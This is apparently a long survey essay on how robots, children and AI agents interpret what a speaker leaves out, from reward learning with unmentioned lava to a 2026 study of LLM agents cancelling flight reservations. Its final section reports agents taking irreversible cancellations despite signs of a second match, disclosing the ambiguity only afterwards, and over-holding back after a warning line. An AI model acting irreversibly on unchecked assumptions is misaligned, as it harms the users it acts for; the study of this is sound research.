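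*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method beyond grids by replacing the hand-written rules with learned models. The program could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator after seeing one snapshot of an expert performing it. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) applies a related idea to tidying, where a robot decides where to put new objects based on how the room is already arranged and how its owner has arranged things before.

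### Language models that fill in what is missing

The programs of 2017 and 2019 ran in small artificial worlds and had no information about what lava or a vase is. A language model is trained on text that describes lava as deadly, so it could supply the missing weight. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 used language models to decide which features a reward should include.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) has GPT-4o revise a robot's list of features after a person corrects the robot. The model can add, broaden or remove a feature. If the correction is "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can add the laptop and then broaden it to all electronic devices, so the robot also avoids a phone nobody mentioned. The tests included a grid with a swamp, lava and a harmless meadow, and a kitchen with hot appliances. When a feature had to be broadened, the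 method scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), while a method that could only add features scored 0.59.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a language model to decide what a robot should ignore. Given a demonstration and the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the model marks the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. Training penalises the reward function if its score changes with anything irrelevant. The method deliberately uses the indifference reading because a robot with few demonstrations easily picks up accidental patterns, and ignoring what the instruction leaves out removes many of them. It performed up to 15% better than earlier methods with up to 4.7 times less data. But the learned reward gives the robot no reason to keep away from a person standing beside the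 laptop, so the robot needs a separate safeguard for that.

A language model can also add preferences that nobody has. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for teaching a simulated robot to walk. The reward used sensible quantities (speed, posture and height), but it penalised walking faster than one metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though neither was a mistake in the task. It even favoured standing still, so learning had to undo part of it first. In a set of simulated manipulation tasks, however, a reward from the language model was the most useful of the study's three starting points.

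Lava is an easy case for a language model because practically everyone wants to avoid it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that its method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), models had to infer such preferences from a person's behaviour. Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly identified about 63% of preferences between options and about 52% of preferences about sequences.

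### Not caring and not paying attention

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why behaviour alone may not settle the matter. Someone teaches a robot to carry coffee by guiding its arm. She keeps the cup upright every time, but her distance from a laptop varies. She may not mind how close the cup gets, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker and colleagues model the chance of each demonstration $\tau$ as

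$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about feature $i$ and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she paid to it. Only the product of the two matters, and it is zero if either one is. The indifference reading and uninformative silence therefore predict exactly the same demonstrations, and no amount of similar data can separate them.

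Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. GPT-5.2 filters out those that a typical person would not care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the remaining features and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, these new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations given without the robot's explanation made it worse by 0.018. The effect is small. Because the researchers had told participants what to care about, the study tests whether naming a feature helps people attend to it, not whether the robot can recognise someone who really doesn't care.

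Giving new demonstrations is hard work for the person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show two possible movements and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to, starts over on those the person neglected, and gives close to zero weight to those a language model classifies as irrelevant. In simulations, this produced a reward 13.0% better after five questions than a standard method that relied equally on all the demonstrations.

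The robot's questions focus on the neglected features. If the language model wrongly classifies a feature as irrelevant, the robot gives it a starting weight near zero and has little reason to ask about it, much like the robot whose designer forgot the lava.

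## Teachers who leave things out: children with a toy and programs that learn from speech

The engineer who forgot about lava meant nothing by her silence, but a teacher chooses what to show for the learner's benefit, so the learner has a reason to notice what she leaves out. If a helpful teacher knows that a toy lights up as well as squeaks, she will probably show the light. A pupil who sees her show only the squeak therefore has some evidence that there is no light.

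In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested whether preschoolers draw this conclusion. They built a toy out of coloured plastic pipes. The toy did four things, none obvious from looking at it. It squeaked when someone pulled a yellow tube out of a purple one, a blue tube lit up when someone pressed a hidden button, a small pad played notes, and two black tubes had mirrors inside.

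The participants were 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. An adult introduced the toy to each child in one of four ways:

- In the complete lesson, she said that she would show the child how her toy worked. She made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again.
- In the interrupted lesson, she did the same but then broke off, saying that she had forgotten to write something down and had to see to it right away.
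- In the accident, she said that she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by chance, and then repeated the action.
- In the fourth condition, she held up the toy and put it down without demonstrating anything.

She then invited the child to play and work out what the toy did.

| Average per child | Complete lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
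| Different kinds of action | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The children who got the complete lesson differed significantly on every measure from the other groups taken together. Playing time alone would be weak evidence, because they played for only 14 seconds less than the children who saw the accident. But they also found fewer of the toy's other functions, an average of 0.72 against 1.20. Stopping sooner does not fully explain this difference, because they also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute (3.16, against 3.75 to 4.90 in the other groups).

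The adult's words cannot explain the difference between the two lessons, since she used the same ones until she broke off.

### Why the interruption matters

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result with a model of an ideal learner:

$$P_L(h \mid d) \propto P_T(d \mid h)\,P_L(h)$$

$$P_T(d \mid h) \propto P_L(h \mid d)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the toy and $d$ is a demonstration. $P_L$ stands for the learner's beliefs, and $P_T$ for the probability that the teacher chooses that demonstration. The teacher favours demonstrations that would lead the learner to the truth, and the learner takes this into account. Each formula depends on the other, so the calculation starts with a learner who ignores how the teacher chose the demonstration, then alternates between the two formulas.

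Suppose the learner knows that the toy squeaks and thinks there is an even chance that it also lights up. Taken at face value, a demonstration of the squeak alone leaves the probability of a light at 0.5, while a demonstration of both functions raises it to 1. A teacher whose toy does both, choosing demonstrations in proportion to these probabilities, shows both functions two thirds of the time and the squeak alone one third of the time. A teacher whose toy only squeaks always shows just the squeak. A learner who sees only the squeak can therefore put the probability that there is no light at $1/(1 + 1/3)$, or 0.75. Repeating the calculation raises it to 0.83.

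If the teacher was going to start with the squeak anyway, and something stops her after the first function, she shows only the squeak whether or not the toy has a light. The demonstration is equally likely in both cases, so the probability that the toy has a light stays at 0.5.

The adult who had just found the toy did not meet the competence assumption, because she didn't know what else it did. The interrupted teacher did meet it, but her silence was still uninformative because she had no chance to finish. Likewise, if the woman in the kitchen said "Put the plates and the glasses in" and then ran to answer the phone, her friend would have little reason to think her list was complete.

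### Lessons meant for somebody else

A teacher also leaves out what she thinks her pupil already knows. In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues therefore varied who the lesson was for. Each of 64 preschoolers saw an adult make the toy squeak. Some were taught directly, some overheard the adult teaching another child about two metres away, and some overheard her teaching their own parent. A fourth group saw her play with the toy while saying to herself that she liked to make it squeak.

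Children who were taught directly later found an average of 0.50 of the toy's three other functions, compared with 0.75 for those who overheard a lesson for another child, 1.00 for those who saw the adult play, and 1.31 for those who overheard a lesson for a parent. A child can reasonably assume that another child knows about as much as she does, so a teacher would leave out the same things for both. A lesson for a parent is less informative because the teacher may have skipped the light, thinking that grown-ups know about it or don't find it interesting.

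The children may also have paid less attention when the pupil was their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues could not rule this out entirely, but they note that the children were just as likely to learn about the squeaker in that condition.

If this explanation is right, it also applies to orders. Suppose the woman in the kitchen tells her flatmate to clear up and says nothing about the board, because the flatmate knows how she treats it. If the friend overhears, he can't read her silence as the flatmate can, because he doesn't have that knowledge.

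The experiments do not show that teaching itself makes children less curious. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, gave preschoolers the usual signals of a lesson but in one condition let them discover how the toy worked. The signals did not restrict how widely these children then explored. The model predicts this result, because there was no demonstration from which the teacher could have left a function out.

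### Judging a teacher who left something out

The conclusion that the toy only squeaks was wrong, because the adult had deliberately taught only one of its four functions. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) describes a 2014 study in which Hyowon Gweon and three colleagues tested whether children think less of a teacher for such an omission. Six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach a pupil one function of a toy. For some children the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. The puppet behaved identically in both cases, but the children rated it lower when it had left out three functions.

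Gweon and Asaba repeated this with children who rated both kinds of teacher. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds told the teachers apart regardless of which they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the fully informative teacher first.

Younger children therefore rely on a teacher to be complete at an age when they cannot yet reliably criticise one who isn't. Gweon and Asaba suggest that these children have trouble thinking of what the teacher could have done instead, and cite a similar result for language. Shown a picture of a sleeping cat, cow and dog, four-year-olds accept the sentence "the cat and the cow are sleeping", but they reject it when it begins with "only", which draws their attention to the dog the sentence left out.

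Children also consider whether a teacher knew about what she left out. Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon, in *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, had 34 preschoolers rate five teachers of a toy with four functions. One teacher knew only some of the functions and taught all that she knew, while another taught just as few but knew all four. The children rated the first teacher higher. Nobody had told them what she knew, so they had to work it out by watching her explore the toy.

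The children did not fully excuse this teacher, whom they still rated below the one who knew and taught everything. That comparison needs some care, since the researchers had told the children beforehand that the fully informative teacher was an example of excellent teaching. But the lower rating still makes sense, because a teacher can leave a pupil knowing less without being at fault.

Leaving things out can also be good teaching. Bass and colleagues describe an earlier study with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which worked. Children preferred a teacher who pressed just those three to one who pressed all 20, if the pupil already expected most buttons to do nothing.

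### Speakers who have seen only part of it

With the toy, children had to judge a teacher's knowledge from what she did. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) told adults how much a speaker knew and measured how this affected their understanding of the speaker's words. Each of three objects might have a certain property. The speaker had looked at one, two or all three of them, and the listener knew how many. After hearing a statement, such as one containing "some", the listener divided 100 dollars among the possible numbers of objects with the property, from zero to three.

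Suppose a speaker says that some of three parcels contain a book. If she has opened all three, she could have said "all" if each had contained one, so "some" suggests that at least one does not. If she has opened only two, she could not have said "all" even if both contained books, so the listener learns nothing from her not saying it.

The bets followed this pattern. Listeners took "some" to mean "not all" when the speaker had seen everything, and this inference weakened when she had seen only part. Goodman and Stuhlmüller account for this with a version of the rational speech act model in which the speaker knows only what she has seen.

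### A program that marks down what goes unmentioned

A program can also draw conclusions from omissions without calculating anything about the speaker. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes such a learner, built for a game in which a robot has eight seconds to collect coloured shapes. A teacher can see how many points each shape is worth, from −10 to 10, but the learner can't. In one version, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. After each of ten rounds, the teacher types a message.

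The researchers first had 104 pairs of people play. Teachers wrote things like "Keep it up excellent", "Top left would have been better" or "I think Yellow is bad". The simplest program, which the researchers call literal, extracts two things from such a message. One is a list $\mathbf{f}$ of the features it concerns, and the other is a score $\zeta$ for how positive it sounds, from −30 to 30. The program assumes that

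$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

where $w$ contains the value of each feature. In words, the tone of the message should match the value of what it is about, give or take some noise. The program starts with every value at zero, with a variance of 25, and sets the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to 0.5. A message praising blue squares with a score of 13 raises their estimated value to $13 \times 25/25.5$, or about 12.7. The values of everything else stay at zero.

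The second program, called pragmatic, adds two rules. If a message has no detectable tone, as with the bare words "pink circles", the program treats it as praise with a score of 15. And after every update, it makes another for all the features the message did not mention, with a score of −30, the lowest on the scale. So when a teacher praises blue squares, the program also treats her message as strong criticism of everything else.

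Sumers and colleagues justify the second rule with Grice's requirement that speakers be relevant. If teachers describe the important features, then the features they leave out are not useful for deciding what to do. That argument supports the indifference reading, which would leave unmentioned features near zero. But the rule pushes them below zero, so the robot avoids them, which is close to the exclusion reading.

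A third program was a small neural network, trained on 388 rounds from the human games to predict the values directly from messages and behaviour. It had no built-in rule for omissions. The researchers tested all three programs on messages replayed from the human games and with 148 new teachers playing live. The table shows each learner's average score over ten rounds, as a percentage of the maximum possible score.

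| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal program | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores. But some of the humans ignored their teachers, so the human score of 44.3 is not an upper limit. The network did better with messages from many teachers than from only one, which suggests that individual styles made learning harder.

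The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from marking down unmentioned features, because the pragmatic program also had the rule about neutral messages. The researchers chose the score of −30 by trying various numbers and keeping the one that worked best in this game.

Such a harsh rule probably worked partly because teachers seldom described what to avoid. As the chopping board example in the first section showed, not mentioning a thing suggests the speaker doesn't want it if she is more likely to ask for what she wants than to warn against what she doesn't. But the pragmatic program applies the rule even to warnings. When a teacher writes "I think Yellow is bad", the program also lowers its estimates for pink and blue, though a person would more likely conclude that those colours are fine.

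### A program that treats the unmentioned as irrelevant

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, used omissions to build training data. Reward models estimate how much a person would like something, and developers often train them by showing people two options at a time and recording which they prefer. When someone picks one of two mushrooms, the choice alone doesn't show whether colour, shape or smell decided it. The researchers therefore also asked people which features mattered, and assumed that any they didn't mention did not.

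Suppose someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one and mentions only the colour. The program infers that weight played no part, so it swaps the weights and adds an example in which the same person prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light red one. A preference for light mushrooms can't explain both examples, so training attributes the preference to colour. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person names one, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five, so one answer yields 31 extra examples.

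This inference has two versions. The bolder one assumes that weight is irrelevant in general and would fill in any weights. Peng and colleagues chose the more cautious version, which uses only the two weights the person saw. Someone who ignores a difference of ten grams may still care about a difference of a kilogram.

The full method combined these extra examples with direct questions about features, such as which mushroom had the better colour. In simulations, it learned accurate preferences from fewer comparisons than the standard method. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, which is also when a user can correctly leave out the most features. The simulated users always named exactly the features that mattered, so in these tests every omission meant the user was indifferent to that feature.

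People are less exact, so for a second test Peng and colleagues took real messages about flights and had GPT-4 list the features each one mentioned. The method still beat the standard one. It also worked better in a study with 36 people and mushrooms, where adding a description did not make the task significantly slower or more frustrating than simply choosing. With 12 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The participants were also given written preferences to express, so they knew precisely what mattered.

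Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) treat omissions more cautiously in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, the source of the flight messages. In their example, a user picks an expensive JetBlue flight and says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." A program that looked only at the choice might conclude that the user likes expensive flights. The words suggest that the user chose it for the airline, so their program stays uncertain about the user's price preference. The user may well prefer cheap flights but care more about flying JetBlue.

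That possibility means the swapping method can record false preferences. Suppose a traveller will pay up to 50 dollars extra to fly with JetBlue. She prefers a JetBlue flight at 200 dollars to a Delta flight at 300, and she mentions only the airline, her main reason, because the price also favours JetBlue. The program swaps the prices and wrongly records that she would take JetBlue at 300 dollars over Delta at 200, when she wouldn't pay the extra 100 dollars.

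### Help with instructions, harm with descriptions

Two years after the study with coloured shapes, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, replaced the fixed rule with a model of the speaker. Participants acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction to take a particular mushroom, such as the spotted red one, or a description of a feature's value, such as "Spotted is +1". Some tourists visited only the patch the guide could see, while others went on to one or three more patches hidden from the guide.

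The program assumes that a guide chooses the message that will earn the tourist the most. The number of patches is $H$, and the usefulness of a message $u$ is

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

The first term covers the patch in view, and the second covers the unseen patches. If the tourist will visit only one patch, the guide should say which mushroom to take, but if the tourist will go on alone, the guide should describe a feature that will matter elsewhere. The program infers what the guide probably values from the message, much as inverse reward design infers the intended reward from a written one.

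After removing people who failed the checks, the researchers had 2,772 messages from 99 participants. For each message, they compared the program's expected reward in unseen patches with a literal listener's. Reasoning about the guide raised the expected reward by an average of 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions.

An instruction such as "take the spotted red one" leaves out the reason for the choice. A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. The reasoning program infers that spots or redness are probably good and uses this to choose among other mushrooms. The literal listener learned nothing it could use elsewhere, so the reasoning program had a lot of room to do better.

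A description already contains the general information. The literal listener takes spots to be worth exactly +1. The reasoning program assumes a guide who cares only about results and might therefore exaggerate, so it treats a true value of +2 as quite possible. But the participants nearly always told the truth, so the program's assumption about the speaker was wrong and led it to doubt a correct statement.

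The program also made inferences about features that a description left out. After "Green is +2", it assigned a low probability to any texture being worth +2 or −2, since a guide would have wanted to mention a value that large. This is milder than marking unmentioned features down, because they could still be slightly good or slightly bad. Sumers and colleagues attribute the loss on descriptions to the missing assumption of truthfulness, but did not test a program that had it.

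In the 2020 game, by contrast, the pragmatic rules had helped most with descriptions. The two results do not really conflict. Teachers in the game wrote in their own words and often left out whether a feature was good or bad, so the learner could use the rules to infer it. The guides in 2022 chose an exact number from a menu, which left less to infer.

### Expecting a lesson that nobody is giving

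*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) provides the most direct measurement of the harm from a wrong speaker model. In it, a robot learns by watching a person move around. The robot starts with the information that walking on pavement is fine and has to learn whether walking on grass is too.

A person who doesn't object to grass and is just going somewhere is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement. A person teaching the robot that grass is fine will always walk on the grass. The robot starts with even chances that grass is fine, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just going somewhere, the probability that grass is fine falls to $0.5/1.5$, or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were fine.

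Out of 100 people who don't mind grass and aren't teaching, about 50 will take the pavement. Both robots would then guess that grass is off limits, but only the one that expects a lesson is certain, and no later evidence can change its guess.

Milli and Dragan prove that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let $H_0$ be a person who acts for her own purposes and $H_1$ one who teaches. Let $R_0$ be a robot that assumes the first kind of person and $R_1$ one that assumes the second. If $U$ is the result they both care about, such as how accurately the robot learns, then

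$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof takes three steps, one for each inequality:

1. $R_0$ is by definition the best possible reply to a person who isn't teaching, so with her it does at least as well as $R_1$.
2. Someone who adapts her behaviour to teach $R_0$ does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't.
3. $R_1$ is the best reply to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as $R_0$.

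The worst pairing is therefore a robot that assumes the person is teaching and a person who isn't. The proof requires the robot to have a correct model of each kind of person, which real robots lack.

Milli and Dragan tested this on recordings of 60 people moving through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose the player points. In half the conditions, people had only to score well. In the other half, they knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. As the proof predicts, the robot designed to assume that people were teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the other robot did with people who were.

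The robot that expected lessons also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who *were* teaching, though that difference could be due to chance. One reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the model's teacher than like its ordinary person. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected lessons fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. But 90% would still have put it ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

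A more accurate model of people did not fix this. Milli and Dragan give a mathematical example of why it might not. Some behaviour fits only one preference, so predicting its frequency more exactly does not help the robot identify that preference. Better predictions help when behaviour fits several preferences, but a model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about this behaviour. Omissions usually fit several preferences. A model could predict most of what the woman in the kitchen says and still misjudge how often she doesn't mention a board that she wants washed.

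The mushroom experiment seems to point the other way. When the 2022 program did not know how many patches a tourist would visit, it earned an expected 0.91 per mushroom by assuming four and 0.83 by assuming one, while the literal listener earned 0.79. So expecting a speaker to teach for the future helped there, even as a blanket assumption. But the speakers were guides trying to help, and many of their tourists did go on to other patches. The two papers also use "literal" differently. Milli and Dragan's literal robot works out what a person wants from her behaviour, whereas the literal listener in the mushroom experiment learns nothing general from an instruction.

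### What children adjust to

The 2020 program subtracts the same amount for a missing feature whether the teacher had finished, broke off mid-sentence or never knew about the feature. Preschoolers with the toy treated these cases differently. The fixed rule still did nearly as well as people in its own game, because the game was designed so that the difference rarely mattered. Every teacher could see the value of every object and had unlimited time to type.

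Giving a program a little of the children's flexibility would not be hard. In the squeak and light example, let $q$ be the probability that the teacher had finished. A teacher whose toy squeaks and lights up now shows the squeak alone with probability $q/3 + (1-q)$. If she had certainly finished, the learner's probability that there is no light is 0.75, as before. It falls to 0.6 if there is an even chance that she had finished, and to 0.5 if she was certainly cut off.

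Sumers and colleagues tried something similar with their mushroom guides. One version of the program estimated how many patches a guide had in mind from the message, instead of assuming a number, since an instruction suggests a short visit and a description a long one. It earned 0.94, slightly more than the best fixed assumption and a little more than a version that was given the true number. Apparently the participants did not always speak as the theory predicted for the tours they had been shown. However, Milli and Dragan's robot did no better when it used a model in which people were partly teaching and partly not, so estimating an extra quantity does not always help.

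Today's language models can recognise some differences between speakers without being built for it, but they don't necessarily act on those differences, as Bila and colleagues found in 2026 with Pia and Lisa. The robot that Merker and colleagues built the same year asks the person instead.

Children can allow for a teacher's interruption or ignorance only if they notice some sign of it, and the adult who gave the complete lesson showed none. A confident teacher who has forgotten the light would mislead them in the same way. But children can learn from having been misled. In the 2014 study by Gweon and her colleagues, the same puppet later showed one function of a new toy. Children who knew that it had left out three functions the first time searched the new toy more widely than children who had seen it teach everything.

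## Cancelling a reservation when two match

A child watching a confident teacher can't tell that she has left out the toy's light. An agent looking something up for its user can be in the same position, because a search may leave out a record without any sign. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." The user doesn't say which flight because she assumes there is only one, but there are two, and a cancellation can't be undone.

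The search may list both reservations, show one and report a total of two, or show one without a total. In the last case, the second reservation appears in neither the order nor the search result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested what agents do in each case and proposed a standard for when they may act.

### What "the reservation" takes for granted

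The user's assumption is a *presupposition*, something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example of "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago," which presupposes that the country has exactly one prime minister.

Presuppositions are harder to get rid of than implicatures. Even the negated instruction, "Don't cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva," presupposes a single reservation. The woman in the kitchen could cancel the implicature about the chopping board by adding that she hadn't looked at what else there was. But it would be odd for the user to say, "Cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, and there are several."

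The agent could cancel either flight if she were indifferent, but she hasn't left the choice to it, because as far as she knows there is no choice to make. Her silence is therefore no evidence of which flight she means.

Hearers normally accept what a speaker presupposes, which Lewis (1979) called accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. If someone says "All Fred's children are asleep", the others start to assume that Fred has children, "provided that nobody objects". But accommodating the presupposition that Sophia Silva has booked only one flight doesn't make it true. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a search result can serve as the objection. An agent that finds two bookings therefore has a reason not to assume there is only one.

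Lewis also takes "the pig" to mean the most salient pig rather than the only one, since "The pig is grunting, but the pig with floppy ears is not" can be true. If the user and the agent were both looking at one reservation on a screen, "the reservation" would pick it out well enough, just as "the board" picks out the board on the counter even if there is another in the drawer. But the most salient reservation for the agent is the one its search returned, and the user can't see the search result, so Lewis's point doesn't excuse the agent.

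### Seen, answered or disclosed

The standard applies to every claim that an action rests on, whether the user presupposed it or stated it. In a simplified form of the rule that Zhao and colleagues give, an agent may take action $a$ on instruction $u$ if and only if

$$\Pi(u) \subseteq S_a \cup A_a \cup D_a$$

Here $\Pi(u)$ is the set of claims that the action rests on. Each of them must belong to at least one of the other three sets:

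- *Seen* ($S_a$). The claim is true in every situation that fits what the agent has observed, for example because a search that lists all matches returned one.
- *Answered* ($A_a$). The agent asked the user about the claim, and before the action she either settled it or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- *Disclosed* ($D_a$). The agent told the user about the claim while she could still undo the action.

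Two reservations match, so the claim that only one reservation fits is false. Since cancelling is final, the agent has to ask which flight she means. If the airline allowed 24 hours to reinstate a booking, the agent could cancel one and immediately tell her about the other.

The law on human agents contains a similar rule, but it doesn't expect them to ask about everything. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent also has implied authority to do what it reasonably believes the task requires. The Supreme Court of Missouri applied the limits of this authority in *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978). David Leahy told a stockbroker to buy 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum when the market opened. Trading in the shares was suspended at the time. The broker placed the order during the suspension, which committed Leahy to a pooled price of $18.25. Soon after trading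 resumed, the shares were selling for $16. Leahy had wanted the broker to wait for trading to resume, and he refused to pay. The broker's firm sold the shares at $13.25 and sued him for the loss.

The court held that the broker "should have realized the possibility of conflicting interpretations" and asked, so the firm had to bear the loss. It relied on a standard summary of agency law. Under that summary, by contrast, an agent who has no notice of the facts that create the ambiguity may act on a reasonable belief about what the client wants. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1970) made the same distinction when it held that a title company had a duty to call its client once it faced an ambiguity.

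An agent has notice of a second match only if the search reports it. When the search shows only the first match, the standard is stricter than the law. The agent should ask every time, because it hasn't established that only one reservation fits. Zhao and colleagues accept, however, that an agent can't know the search leaves out other matches if the tool's description suggests a full list. They regard a wrong cancellation in that case as a fault in the tool more than in the agent.

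### When looking cannot help

Imagine two worlds, one in which Sophia Silva has a single reservation and one in which she has two. The search returns only the first match. If everything the agent may read looks the same in both worlds, it will act without asking equally often in both. The proof follows the agent move by move:

1. At the start, the agent has the same instruction in both worlds, so each possible first move is equally likely in both.
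2. If it looks something up, each possible result is also equally likely in both.
3. Its next move depends only on what it has seen so far, so that is equally likely too. The same reasoning applies until the agent either acts or asks.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit. If the two worlds look slightly different to the agent, it can act at different rates in them, but the difference in rates can be no larger than the difference in how likely its observations are in each world.

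The same limit applies to any argument from silence, which needs a source that would probably have read differently if the missing thing had existed. Suppose one customer in ten has a second reservation. If the search lists every match, a result with one entry lowers the probability of a second from 0.1 to zero. If the search can return only one entry, the probability stays at 0.1. An agent that is 90% sure the search lists everything would put the probability of a second at about 0.01. An agent that treats the result as complete is making the closed-world assumption again, but nobody has committed to making this list complete.

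A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't remove the limit, because it can only make the agent act less often, by the same amount whether one record matches or two. Zhao and colleagues tested a line that told agents to ask if the user's description fitted more than one record. When the search showed only the first match, no agent's rate of acting with this line differed by more than nine percentage points between the two cases. For 23 of the 36 agents they call "earlier", the line cut the rate of acting by more than 20 points even when only one record matched, so these agents held back more often when there was nothing to resolve.

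The standard may require too many questions. If only one customer in fifty has a second reservation, and the search returns the wrong one half the time, acting without asking goes wrong in 1% of cases. A user who would rather have one mistake than a hundred unnecessary questions might prefer the agent to act. Yet the standard requires the agent to look or ask, however small the chance of a second match. That seems right for cancelling a flight, but too strict for an action that does little harm if it goes wrong.

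### What agents did

For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva. Each agent had one tool to search, one to read a record and one to take an irreversible action, and its instructions described only its role. The 36 earlier agents were models from many companies. Three others, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, were the newest Claude and GPT models available to the researchers in October 2026. Each agent normally had 80 runs per condition. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent acted.

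| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two matches | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| The first of two, with a total of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
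| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates in the first two rows are nearly the same, as the bound predicts. The note also illustrates the bound, because it made the newest models just as cautious when only one record existed as when two matched. With only one record, Opus 5.5 acted in 4% of runs, GPT-6.1 sol in 13% and GPT-6 astra in 6%.

The earlier agents did much worse when given a total than when given a full list, although both show that two reservations match. Most of them could report the total correctly when asked, so they had not simply overlooked it. Many mentioned it in their reasoning and still cancelled the reservation they could see.

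The agents could have opened the second record with one more search. They acted in 8% of the 855 runs in which they opened it and in 74% of the 2,025 runs in which they didn't. The agents chose whether to look, so part of this difference may reflect how cautious they already were. The newest models opened the second record in every run.

*Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026), however, examined logs from software that shortens long tool results before they reach coding agents, and found that no agent ever asked for the next part of a shortened result. The finding comes from a single deployment, and in most of those cases the agent may not have needed the rest.

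Some agents mentioned the second reservation, but too late. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B cancelled despite a total of two, it told the user about the other match only after the cancellation, which couldn't be undone. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, 12 acted despite the total in at least some runs. Eleven of the 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs, so they usually failed to meet the third condition as well.

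### "There is only one"

If the user states her presupposition outright, the agent has a definite claim to check. Stating it helped when the claim was about the record the agent was going to act on. In one request, the user asks the agent to delete the folder "Q3 Drafts" and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Across 16 such tasks, stating the false claim reduced how often the agents acted from 67% to 28%, among the 27 earlier agents that usually acted when the claim was true.

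Adding a claim had the opposite effect when the claim was about a competing record. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and the search reported two, the 18 agents that usually acted on a single match acted 78% of the time, up from 65%. GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 79% of runs without the extra sentence but only 5% with it, and the share of runs in which it acted rose from 9% to 95%.

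The two sets of tasks differ in several ways, so the reason isn't certain. The agents may have checked what the user said about the record in front of them but trusted her about records they hadn't seen. The newest models never acted on the false claim in either set.

### Two customers with the same name

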